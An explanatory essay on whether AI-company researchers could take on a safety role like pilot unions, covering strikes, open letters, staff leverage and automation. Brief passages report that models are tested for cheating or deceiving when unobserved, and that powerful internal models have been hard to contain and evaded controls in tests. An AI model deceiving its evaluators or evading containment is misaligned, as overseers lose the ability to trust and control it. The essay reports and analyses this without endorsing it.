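# Whether AI Lab Technical Staff Could Hold a Safety Role Like Pilot Unions

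## What pilot unions do for air safety, and who would do it at an AI company

The largest pilot union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), was founded in 1931 and represents airline pilots in the United States and Canada. Like other unions, it bargains with employers over pay and schedules. It also trains accident investigators, helps run confidential programs in which pilots report their own errors, and presses governments for safety rules. Over the decades this work has given it a safety role, meaning a recognized part in preventing harm to the public.

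Researchers and engineers at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no organization with that kind of standing. In late 2026, about 1,200 Google DeepMind employees in London were preparing to vote on a union, which made it a practical question whether they could build such an organization and whether it would make anyone safer.

ALPA represents more than 80,000 pilots at 42 airlines, according to *The Generations That Shape Our Union* (Francis, 2026), an article in the union's own magazine. In 2018 it represented just over 60,000 at 34 airlines, according to ALPA's *State of Aviation Safety* (2018), which the union submitted to a US House subcommittee. Its safety arm has more than 450 pilot volunteers, as well as paid aeronautical engineers and safety specialists (ALPA, *Air Safety Organization*). A new AI workers' group would start without such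 members, volunteers or staff.

Much of what the union does depends on two US government bodies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces the safety rules for civil flying. It also issues the license (formally a certificate) that pilots need to work, and can suspend or revoke it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent agency that investigates why aircraft crash and recommends changes, but it does not make the rules or punish anyone.

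### Five functions

Pilots can refuse unsafe work. Suppose a captain waiting to take off in a snowstorm sees that ice has formed on the wings since the last de-icing. The captain can taxi back to the gate, whatever the delay costs the airline, because FAA regulations give the pilot in command the final say over the flight. The FAA could also take away the license of a captain who took off anyway. If the airline disciplines the captain for turning back, the union contests the discipline.

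Reporting hazards is less dramatic and probably does more good. Most hazards never cause a crash, and often only the crew that ran into one knows about it. A crew that climbs past its assigned altitude because of a confusing autopilot setting can report the mistake through a program that the airline, the FAA and usually the union run together. The airline learns about the setting, and the FAA promises to largely forgo punishment. Without that promise, the pilots would be confessing to the agency that licenses them. Pilot unions elsewhere support reporting in simpler ways. *Positive Safety Culture*, a paper from the international federation of pilot unions (IFALPA), describes an Australian union that gives pilots a downloadable checklist and an emergency telephone number to use after an accident or a near miss.

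Unions also join accident investigations. After PSA Flight 5342 collided with an Army helicopter near Washington on January 29, 2025, and Endeavor Air Flight 4819 crashed in Toronto on February 17, ALPA sent trained pilot volunteers and staff to help the authorities, as Francis (2025) recounts in *In Pursuit of Safety*. The NTSB gives the union formal "party" status, which lets its pilots join working groups on matters such as flight operations and human factors. They contribute a working pilot's knowledge of procedures and cockpits. Steve Jangelis, the Delta captain who chairs ALPA's Aviation Safety Group, describes them as "entirely at the direction of the NTSB". Canada's investigating agency usually offers the union only observer status, and the lead investigator decides how the observer takes part.

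Even this supporting role takes preparation. In August 2025, twenty people, including pilots from nine of the union's pilot groups, spent four days in Cleveland learning how the American and Canadian investigators work (Francis, 2025, *Sustaining ALPA's Legacy in Accident Investigation*).

The fourth function is shaping rules, and ALPA's favorite example is Colgan Air Flight 3407, a regional airliner that stalled and crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, killing 50 people. The union took part in the investigation and then campaigned over training and working conditions at regional airlines. The FAA later adopted limits on flight and duty time, known as Part 117, and every airline pilot now needs the highest grade of pilot certificate, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. The union did run a powerful campaign, as Francis writes, but the victims' families lobbied Congress for the same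 changes. The NTSB found that fatigue had probably impaired the pilots but that the extent of its contribution to the crash could not be determined, so Francis overstates the finding in writing that the board cited fatigue as a major contributing factor. The union still had good reasons to push for rest rules. However, the hours requirement makes airline pilots scarcer, which can help a pilot union negotiate higher pay.

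Finally, unions bargain over safety. The FAA left cargo airlines out of Part 117, its rules on pilot duty and rest. A FedEx pilot who flies overnight therefore gets more rest than the older federal rules require only if the company volunteers it or ALPA, the pilots' union, wins it in the contract. A contract can also add protections at passenger airlines, where Part 117 sets only a minimum. This bargaining depends on labor law that obliges the airline to negotiate, and doesn't require the FAA or the NTSB to act.

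The union's members supply the knowledge and a good deal of unpaid time for its safety work, but the authority to ground a flight and the invitation to a crash site come from the government.

### The technical staff of AI companies

At an AI company, the technical staff hold the position closest to that of pilots. These researchers and engineers train, test, secure and deploy the models. Some prepare data and run the training, which can occupy a huge number of chips for months. Others shape how the trained model behaves toward users. Evaluators try to find out what a new model can do, including whether it would help someone make a weapon or break into a network, and whether it cheats or deceives when it detects little risk of being caught. Security engineers guard the model's weights, the file of numbers that a thief would need to copy it. Another large group keeps the finished product running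 for customers.

It is hard to say how many such people there are. The clearest figure is for Google DeepMind's London office, where a union would represent 1,200 employees, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each employ thousands of people, but those totals include salespeople, lawyers and many others who don't work on models. A fair guess is that the three companies' combined technical staff number in the thousands or low tens of thousands. That is far fewer people than ALPA represents, and they work for a handful of employers instead of 42.

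Technical staff can watch a new model for weeks or months before the public can use it. During that time they see it fail tests, read records of its odd behavior and learn which safeguards the company still lacks. Some models are never released, so outsiders may not know there is anything to ask about. Sofia Liguori, a theoretical physicist who resigned from DeepMind over its military contracts, told Steinhorn that AI regulation cannot succeed unless workers have the power to speak, because they see the technology change before anyone else does.

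Technical staff at an AI company may see some problems early without seeing all of them. A person who tunes a model's coding skills may know no more about the company's biology tests than a well-informed journalist does. A pilot, by contrast, sits in the aircraft that might crash and can see its instruments. AI staff would often need to combine results from several teams that do not normally share them to get the full picture. This is an argument for some common channel, though not necessarily for a union.

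In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published a letter warning of grave risks from AI. As The Spokesman-Review reported, they wrote that the companies had "strong financial incentives" to limit oversight, and they asked for more openness and a culture that tolerates criticism. They had no body to negotiate for them, so the companies were free not to respond.

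### What staff decide and what they only advise on

Technical staff make many decisions that never reach executives. They choose which data to use and which tests to run. They decide whether a strange result is a bug or a finding, and how bluntly to write it up. An engineer who notices that a training run has gone wrong can often stop it. These choices matter for safety because a company's leaders learn most of what they know about a model from its evaluators.

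Management makes the larger decisions, such as whether to release a model, how fast to train the next one, and which customers to serve. Staff can advise, protest or leave. According to Steinhorn, the London organizers at DeepMind want to change this with a contract that lets employees refuse certain projects on ethical grounds, above all technology that would allow armed forces to automate killing without restraint. Management argues that a union may legally negotiate over holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts and technologies people work on. If management is right, a union could win the vote and still lack the first of the pilots' functions.

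Anthropic's staff might have a say by a different route, through company stock. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 as US companies must do before first selling shares to the public, provides for a special class of stock for employees other than the co-founders. This stock carries no economic rights and votes "only on certain limited matters". A company controlled by the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees without a financial stake, generally elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI companies, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That gives employees real influence, but they would be using it alongside the founders and against the trustees,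 which is close to the reverse of what a pilot union does.

An open letter from 2026 further blurs the line between staff and management. In it, employees of several frontier AI companies called for the ability to pace the development of the most capable models. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers from OpenAI included its chief scientist and chief research officer. Anthropic endorsed the letter, which its chief executive and several co-founders had signed. Such support makes the letter more likely to have effects, but it also makes the letter a poor guide to what staff could achieve against their employers' wishes, since the letter puts no pressure on a chief executive who signed it. Mowshowitz also reads the S-1 to mean that Anthropic does not intend to pace frontier development on its own and wants most such measures to apply across the industry.

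### Union membership

Very few of these people belong to a union, if they resemble the rest of their occupation. Steinhorn quotes a membership rate of 3.7 percent for American computing jobs, which matches the Bureau of Labor Statistics' data. *Union Members* (2026) counts 239,000 union members among 6,517,000 workers in computer and mathematical occupations in 2025. About 46,000 more were covered by a union contract but did not report being members, which brings the share with union representation to 4.4 percent.

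The best figures for individual occupations come from Unionstats' *Union Membership, Coverage, Density and Employment by Occupation*, a database that three economists maintain. Its latest figures are for 2024.

| Group of US workers | Year | Share who are union members | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft pilots and flight engineers | 2024 | 57.8% | Unionstats |
| All wage and salary workers | 2025 | 10.0% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
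| All private-sector workers | 2025 | 5.9% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Computer and mathematical occupations | 2025 | 3.7% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Computer and information research scientists | 2024 | 1.6% | Unionstats |
| Software developers | 2024 | 1.2% | Unionstats |

Some of these numbers are less reliable than they look. The figure for research scientists, the category closest to AI researchers, is based on 29 survey responses, so it supports "very few" but not an exact percentage. The Bureau's averages for 2025 leave out October, when a government shutdown stopped the survey. These problems are far too small to explain the difference between 58 percent and 1 or 2 percent.

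The gap is probably even wider for airline pilots, because the Unionstats category also includes corporate, charter and other pilots, and unions are strongest at the airlines. *How to Fly Union*, an undated guide for travelers who prefer unionized carriers, lists 16,960 ALPA pilots at Delta, 14,500 pilots in a separate union at American and 10,746 in another at Southwest. Only about a fifth of Delta's workforce is unionized, and nearly all of that fifth are pilots.

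There are several explanations for why computing workers mostly did not unionize. Steinhorn points to high pay and stock options, a practice she traces back to Hewlett-Packard in the late 1930s. The wage data loosely fit her account. Across the economy, full-time union members had higher median weekly earnings in 2025 than nonunion workers, $1,404 against $1,174. In computer and mathematical jobs, union members earned less, $1,665 against $2,045. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that such comparisons do not control for differences in employer, region or age, so the $380 gap does not show that union membership lowers a programmer's pay. But software engineers have few well-paid colleagues who belong to a union.

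There are signs that tech workers are starting to organize. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) profiles Joshua Carroll, a Google product manager who joined the Tech Workers Coalition, a group that helps tech employees organize, after learning of the Israeli military's use of Google technology in Gaza. Concern about military use also drove much of the London campaign. Employees who organize over weapons will not necessarily care as much about the dangers that concern AI safety researchers, such as a model escaping human control. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people in the United States worry more about AI's risk to humanity's survival than about defense contracts, and that this worry might be enough to start a union movement there.

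### Three answers

The DeepMind organizers and Liguori argue from inside the industry that technical staff should organize now, while they can still influence their employers, because they may lose that power once AI can do their work. *Unions for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site with many readers in AI safety, argues for a union that could coordinate slowdowns across companies. JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine, interviewed in Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), also want tech workers to organize on the job, though they think AI has already eroded much of their power.

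Some skeptics argue against relying on staff, because they have too much to lose and the most cautious of them tend to leave. This argument appears mainly in replies to other people's proposals. A commenter on *Unions for AI safety?* doubts that workers will fight over harm to others and expects companies to stop hiring safety-minded people. The discussion in *What if AI safety employees unionised* focuses on unvested stock, the promised shares that employees forfeit if they quit too soon. Another skeptic, replying to *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, questions whether workers would care about safety even as much as management does.

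One position is that institutions should be built first, because a union can do little for public safety without a regulator, an independent investigator and protected ways to report. Nobody prominent in the debate over AI unions has adopted this position, and its best support comes from aviation. Jeff Perin, a Spirit Airlines captain who chairs ALPA's Accident Investigation Board, told ALPA (2024), "It was critical that there were independent government agencies investigating aircraft accidents."

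## The case for organizing AI staff now

The independent agencies that Perin credits took decades to build. People who want AI staff to organize now doubt there is time for that. They think staff can start without such agencies because frontier AI companies cannot easily replace their best researchers.

In *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, published in November 2026, the writer Scott Alexander argues that skilled researchers are so scarce that a company will negotiate with a dozen of them who threaten to leave, whatever the law requires. A union can normally force an employer to bargain only if it has the support of most of the workers it would represent. If Alexander is right, a dozen researchers at a company of thousands could negotiate without that support.

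In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, Garrison Lovely, a journalist who covers the industry, adds that AI staff have limited time to use their power. He counts AI researchers among the world's most powerful people and points out that they spend their days trying to make themselves obsolete. If they succeed, he tells them, "your leverage goes away first, then ours."

### Why a dozen people might be enough

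Suppose twelve people who know how to keep a months-long training run from failing tell management that they will leave unless outside evaluators can test the next model before release. If management refuses, it has to find twelve others with the same experience, most of whom work for rivals, and the next model may slip by months. Agreeing to the tests might delay the release by a few weeks. The company therefore has good reason to negotiate, even if no court would order it to.

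The companies' spending suggests that losing such people is expensive. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition for hires in 2025 drove pay for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. These researchers also got favorable stock vesting schedules and wide freedom to share their views on social media. An OpenAI investor told Axios, Curi's outlet, that AI chief executives have to prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep them.

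Those prices apply to a small group, though. Any captain qualified on the Boeing 737 can command any of an airline's 737s, so ALPA's strength depends on how many captains act together. At an AI company, a few dozen people may hold most of the bargaining power, while an engineer who maintains the customer app holds far less. A union of thousands of engineers that included none of those few dozen might worry management less than Alexander's dozen would. Yet those few dozen need a union least, since they can probably already get a meeting with the chief executive.

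A dozen researchers also speak only for themselves. They could just as easily threaten to leave because safety tests were delaying their work, and the company would have the same reason to give in. A union that needed votes from a wider membership would be less likely to make that threat, but its members might also care more about pay.

Threatening to quit is better suited to winning higher pay than to improving safety. A researcher can get more money by joining a rival, but one who leaves over safety and joins a rival will still be building much the same thing. Leaving the field avoids that problem but ends whatever influence the researcher had inside the company.

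Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and publicly attacked the company's safety practices. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI (quoted in Fortune, 2026). *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) credits the resignation with drawing public attention to AI safety. Curi was impressed that several of Coxon's former colleagues at Anthropic endorsed the concerns and kept their jobs. Unlike Coxon, they could still take part in decisions about the next model.

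An organized group could go further than those colleagues did. The best reason to prefer a union to a series of resignations is that union members could put pressure on the company by stopping work together, without having to give up their jobs.

Coxon's criticism is also an argument for organizing across companies. According to Fortune, Coxon thinks that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they believe no rival would act as responsibly as they will. Someone who believes this has a reason not to slow down alone. An organization with members at several companies could ask all of them for the same limit on the same day, so no group of employees would have to worry about handing the lead to a more careless rival. But the organization would need enough members at every important company for the promise to be believable.

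### What staff pressure has achieved

Employees' clearest recent success involved a political donation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums). According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, employees raised concerns about the company's links to the group and pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify them at a tense meeting in May 2026. On June 1, OpenAI published a post distancing itself from the super PAC. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that another executive, Jason Kwon, had previewed the post for employees.

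Four months later Brockman told staff that there were no plans for a second $25 million. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) quotes the phrase "so much of a distraction". Employees seem to deserve much of the credit, since some of them had openly criticized the group and Brockman explained the decision to them. The June post is a weaker victory, because employees won a public statement but it was not clear that OpenAI's relationship with the super PAC had changed. OpenAI says it neither funds nor directs the super PAC, but Transformer found that one of the group's operatives had described the company as a "corporate funder" with "a say".

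Researchers also told Axios that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's positions follow from what it sees in its own technology. Curi adds that executives had come to expect some regulation as the political backlash against AI grew, and wanted to shape the rules. All three explanations could be true at once, so OpenAI's support for the bills is poor evidence of how much staff pressure achieved by itself.

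The company also gave up fairly little in making these concessions. As far as anyone has reported, none of them delayed a model or lost the company a customer. Lovely wants AI workers to use their power, and thinks they have a lot of influence over whether their employers sign a Pentagon contract. But Lovely also thinks they probably cannot turn those employers away from their main goal of automating human work.

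Even on military contracts, employee protest has had mixed results. Google let a Pentagon contract called Project Maven lapse in 2019 after widespread employee opposition, and the data company Palantir took it over. In 2024 Google fired 50 employees who had protested a contract with the Israeli government. In 2026 nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 from OpenAI signed a letter opposing the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. More than 600 Google employees later asked their chief executive to keep the company's AI out of classified work. Google still signed a deal that allows the Pentagon "any lawful use" of its AI in classified settings.

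The job market may be part of the explanation. For *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?*, Blanc (2026) interviewed the labor organizer JS Tan together with Clarissa Redwine. Tan says tech workers used to have a lot of individual bargaining power because they could leave for another job. Employers kept them by offering perks and discretion over their work, and often by living up to their politics. After interest rates rose in 2022, companies became less willing to spend, and layoffs followed, some of them aimed at AI ethics teams. Tan also blames a turn to the right among tech employers, who saw their employees' unrest as a problem to solve.

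This history supports Alexander's theory, since employees seem to have won more when they were harder to replace. It also shows how fast they can lose that power, as Google's engineers did between 2019 and 2024 without becoming less skilled. Top AI researchers have so far avoided this loss, but they would be unwise to assume that a few very good years will continue.

Anthropic may not be a real exception, because its staff were pushing in a direction that management already favored. The company refused to sign a deal with the Pentagon without guarantees that the military would not use its models for domestic mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons, and the Trump administration responded by labeling it a supply chain risk. Curi reports that researchers complicated the company's later efforts to reach an agreement. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned publicly about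 AI surveillance weeks before the dispute.

OpenAI has also shown that it will dismiss staff, firing three employees on October 1, 2026, a day after news broke of Brockman's decision. They say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Whichever account is right, being hard to replace did not save their jobs. A pilot in their position would have had a union to contest the decision. This everyday protection may matter more to most employees than the power to make threats.

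### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

More than a thousand employees have already signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 28, 2026, that asks the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the goal as an international framework that could throttle development.

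*Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), includes a copy of the signatory list saved on the day of publication. It lists 1,134 signers, 867 by name and 267 anonymously. Within days the total had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026).

The signers asked for preparations rather than an immediate slowdown, and they accepted that no single company could realistically hold back alone. Mowshowitz, who admires the letter, points out that its drafters chose the word "pacing" over "pause" or "shutdown" and did not spell out the full danger that many of them fear. He thinks they included about as much as they could without losing signatures. That was sensible for a letter to Washington, but it means that a signature shows little about what the signer would give up.

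Executives outside Anthropic also backed the letter that Amodei and other Anthropic co-founders signed. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's chief scientist signed it, as did Ilya Sutskever, who runs the startup Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI endorsed it, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording and that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest".

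With that much support from management, the letter is weak evidence that staff have power of their own. Better evidence would be staff getting an employer to do something it would rather not do. Any extra rest that ALPA wins for FedEx's pilots would count, since the airline would save money without it. Nobody can point to anything comparable here. The signers addressed the government, so the companies could agree with them without giving anything up that week. A rule that slowed every company at once might even suit a company that is worried about being overtaken.

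The number of signatures is hard to interpret for the same reason. Some people probably signed out of deep conviction and would sign something much tougher. Others may have signed because their boss had, or to look responsible with little effort. Nearly a quarter of the first day's signers withheld their names, even though their own leaders supported the letter. Some may have wanted privacy, but if others were afraid of the consequences, far fewer would put their names to a demand that management opposed.

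The letter could still be useful to an organizer. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune that it was "striking" to see so many staff from different companies agree. Most organizing drives begin with someone quietly trying to find out which colleagues are sympathetic. The letter provides a public list of 867 people at competing companies who care enough about the subject to be named. An organizer could ask them to sign a request that requires a sacrifice from their employers, such as a promise to hold back a particular model until outsiders have tested it, and see how many do.

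### Doubts about the companies' own models

Employees have since developed a more immediate worry than the pace of the industry. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests.

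This shifts the organizers' campaign from military customers, the subject of much of the earlier activism, to faults in the company's own product. Colleagues may not share an employee's moral and political objections to a customer, but they can check an employee's report that a model evaded its controls in a test, whatever their views on any war. Such a report is also much closer to a pilot's report of a bad autopilot.

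Some staff are debating whether companies should keep future frontier models for internal use only. If companies did, the employees who work with those models would be among the few people able to warn of a problem, which strengthens the case for organizing soon. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

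Agreeing that something is wrong would not settle what a union should demand, however. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, and others think training should stop. The first group would bargain for better containment and more time to test, but the second would regard such a contract as permission to continue training. Pilots can agree on demands more easily because nearly all of them want the airline to keep flying.

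It is unclear from the companies' replies how much employees would have to force them to do. If management is prepared to hold back a model, a union would mainly be useful for keeping management to that when a competitor releases something better. Lovely scorns promises that nothing enforces. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed that an independent ethics board would govern any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built. The board met once, in 2015. Two years later, DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google, but they stayed after Google raised pay and stock awards for them and their staff.

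### What happens when researchers stop work

When an airline's pilots strike, its flights stop the same day. The airline can't stockpile flights to sell during a strike. It also can't bring in people from another trade, because every replacement needs a license and then training on the type of aircraft. The airline starts to lose money within hours, and thousands of stranded passengers can see that the strike is the cause.

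Customers might notice nothing on the first day of a strike by AI researchers, because the company's finished model would keep answering questions and earning money. The strike would hurt the company later, by delaying its next model. Frontier companies now release new models every few months, so a two-month stoppage could do serious damage, but executives would have those two months to recruit and to persuade people to return.

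A strike by the engineers who keep the service running could disrupt a lab much sooner than a strike by top researchers, because servers fail, traffic surges and security holes need patches. These engineers are easier to hire than top researchers. Alexander's argument concerns scarcity, but a strike's effectiveness also depends on how quickly it causes disruption, so a strong union would need both groups.

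If Anthropic's researchers went on strike for two months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would keep training their models. This would put Anthropic's management under strong pressure to end the strike, which would strengthen the strikers' bargaining position, but the world would gain almost no extra time to prepare for more powerful AI. A strike at one company might therefore win outside testing of that company's next model, which would be useful even if no other company did the same, but it could do little to slow the whole field.

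Strikers would also have to decide who stays at work. A pilots' strike does not make flying more dangerous because the planes are grounded, but an AI model can stay in service during a strike. If the people who watch for misuse, guard the model's weights and investigate strange behavior all walked out, the public would be less safe. A responsible union would exempt them, much as striking nurses usually leave cover for emergencies, but then the employees who know most about the dangers would not be on strike.

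Some of the London organizers at Google DeepMind have considered a less visible method, a "research strike". Staff would hold back the work most likely to improve core products such as Gemini, Google's main AI model, but continue with minor updates so that management did not notice. This would avoid an open confrontation, and it would rely on managers being unable to tell easily whether slow progress was deliberate or due to a hard problem.

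Secretly holding back one's best work is a poor model for a safety role. A captain who refuses to take off because of ice on the wings says so, and the airline can then remove it. If researchers hold back in secret, management learns nothing about the hazard. Worse, it may start to doubt their other reports, including the ones about what a model did in testing.

### How long researchers will be hard to replace

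Unlike pilots, AI researchers have to worry that the systems they build will be able to do their jobs by the time negotiations end. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its AI agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23 percent in March.

The 46 percent estimate covers only tasks of a certain length that someone decided to give to an agent, presumably because they expected the agent to manage them. It therefore doesn't measure AI's share of OpenAI's research, which also requires someone to choose the tasks and judge the results. Still, the rate doubled in seven months, and a strike's effect depends on how much work the company can do without the strikers.

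As a crude example, if agents could reliably do half of every researcher's work, half of the researchers could keep up the old pace with the agents' help, and a walkout by one in ten would barely slow the work. In practice, the half that agents cannot do is likely to be the harder half, and a company cannot spread it evenly over the remaining staff. The few people who can do it might become even more valuable for a while. Automation could therefore reduce most researchers' bargaining power well before it reduced the stars', which would strengthen Alexander's dozen and weaken a broad union.

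OpenAI's spending is consistent with that. Its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. The company pays for both the AI and the researcher, so for now it evidently finds that each makes the other more useful.

Agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Engineers who keep the product running may therefore stay hard to replace for longer than those who monitor its training. If agents take over the monitoring, the staff lose not only bargaining power but also some of their ability to spot danger early, which is bad for safety.

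Organizers reply that models need continuous work. A company can keep earning money from a finished model for a few months, but it will lose customers if the model does not improve, and somebody has to fix the faults that users find. This seems right for 2026. OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, which is too many for a frontier company to rely on them in place of staff. But the reply gets weaker as agents improve, because they could do more of this work instead of people.

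The organizers know this, which is why they want to start now. Lovely expects full automation of AI research to take longer than the most excited people in the industry do, but agrees that it would let companies replace their most expensive employees with computer chips. If a union waited for proof that this was happening, the company would no longer need the people it was trying to organize.

Building a union takes time, too. Tech workers do not yet know which tactics work and will have to learn by experiment, according to the interview with Tan and Redwine in Jacobin. OpenAI's staff acted together within days in November 2023, when most of them threatened to quit unless the board brought back Altman. But a single threat in a crisis takes much less organization than negotiating, investigating complaints and defending colleagues year after year.

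If researchers' power is temporary, their choice of demands matters a great deal. A company can resume political donations once it stops fearing its employees, and it can break a promise to test more carefully. It would find it harder to remove an outside evaluator with a legal right of access, or to undo a law that protects people who report hazards. Staff who expect to be replaceable within a few years should probably put those protections ahead of a permanent role in bargaining, because the protections could still work after the researchers had gone.

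## The case against relying on AI staff for safety

All of these plans assume that staff would use their power to make AI safer. Some people who are just as worried about AI doubt this. They think a union might end up representing employees who want to build faster, or might slow down only the most careful company.

### What most of the staff want

Unions usually settle their demands by majority vote. If most employees at a frontier AI company want to move at least as fast as management does, their union will probably want that too. In the comments on *Unions for AI safety?*, one commenter treats how fast most employees want to move as the main question in judging whether such a union would do good or harm. Another, who had raised the idea with a couple of people at AI companies, suspected that many researchers would want to go faster than their leaders because they enjoy working on new technology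 or own equity. This commenter remembered reading that people had left Google for companies such as OpenAI because they found Google too slow and cautious.

The skeptic in *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* who thinks staff worry less than management also relied on a few conversations, all from before GPT-5 existed. Newer evidence is mixed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing models: "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If Marks is right, many of the most worried people could not vote in a union, because US labor law generally keeps supervisors out.

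On the other side, some of OpenAI's staff have paid to oppose the politics of their president, Greg Brockman. Seven of them gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that backs candidates who want tighter safety rules (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*). The company's top donors also supported Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York whom Brockman wanted to lose (Pho and Waldron, 2026, *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*). These people are clearly sincere, but seven donors can't show how thousands of their colleagues would vote. That would take a secret poll of the staff, and nobody seems to have published one.

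*Unions for AI safety?* replies that skeptics should compare a company that has to bargain with a union to one that doesn't. It argues that the unionized company would be more cautious, even if its staff were not especially careful people. That holds only if the union sometimes wants to say no. The paper's author could not think of a union that had put speed first, but according to *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026), many American unions see reasons to back the AI industry despite its leaders' predictions of huge job losses. Another commenter points out that a union more cautious than management could still do harm if it was less cautious than lawmakers and lobbied them successfully.

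A better reply is that much of a safety role doesn't need a majority. A captain can turn back because of ice without a vote of the other pilots. A contract that stops the company from punishing people who report hazards would protect the one worried engineer on a team of twenty, and the other nineteen might well support it in case they needed it themselves one day. A majority that wanted speed would mainly rule out strikes and demands to slow down, which are what the most ambitious organizers hope for.

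### The OpenAI revolt of November 2023

The staff of a frontier AI company have used their full collective power once, to bring back their chief executive. On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board, which did not answer to investors, dismissed Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid". By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees (97 percent) had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reversed their decision, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* gives the more cautious figure of over 700 out of roughly 770.

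Altman returned within days. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined the board. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and independent directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left it. Fortune (2023) noted that people considered the new members friendlier to investors.

The staff had a financial reason to sign the letter, because the company's collapse would have endangered a pending sale of employee shares. But they also had other reasons, so their signatures don't show that they chose money over safety. The board had accused Altman of a lack of candor without giving details, and their workplace seemed to be falling apart. In *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*, Brockman recalls employees canceling Thanksgiving plans and crowding into backyards to decide what to do. He may overstate their devotion,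 since he had resigned when the board dismissed Altman and was one of the people they were trying to bring back. Refusing to sign also became harder once several hundred colleagues had signed.

Signing the letter was not a vote against safety either, because the board had not told staff that it was dismissing Altman over a safety dispute. Sutskever, who had helped to oust Altman, also signed, and said he "deeply regrets" his part in the ouster (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). He was co-leading OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman AI at the time, so he is very unlikely to have signed because he thought the dangers were trivial.

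Staff also risked unusually little by threatening to leave. Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone who left, and Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, offered to match their cash pay. OpenAI's investors were also working for Altman's return. The revolt therefore shows that AI staff can organize in a weekend when their leaders, their investors and a rich partner all support them, but it provides very little evidence about whether they could do so if all three opposed them.

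The staff's part in this story is a problem for anyone who wants them to act as a check on management. The board was the only body that could remove the chief executive, and when it tried, the staff helped to defeat the attempt. By contrast, pilots who dislike an FAA ruling cannot force out the agency's officials by threatening to move to another airline.

### Who leaves and who gets hired

By the following May, Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's superhuman AI team, had both left the company. Leike said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune (2024) listed their exits among a series of departures from the safety, policy and governance teams. If OpenAI's staff had formed a union that summer, these people could not have voted in it.

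Suppose 450 of a company's 1,000 employees would vote to delay a risky model. If 100 of those 450 resign in protest, and only one in five of their replacements would vote for the delay, support falls from 45 percent to 37 percent. If the company then doubles in size by hiring more people like the replacements, support falls to less than 29 percent. In this example, growth reduces support about as much as the resignations do. OpenAI has gone from 770 employees to thousands since the revolt, so most of its present staff joined afterward. We can only guess whether they are less cautious than the people they joined, but a company that saw safety-minded applicants as troublemakers could make its staff less cautious by not hiring them.

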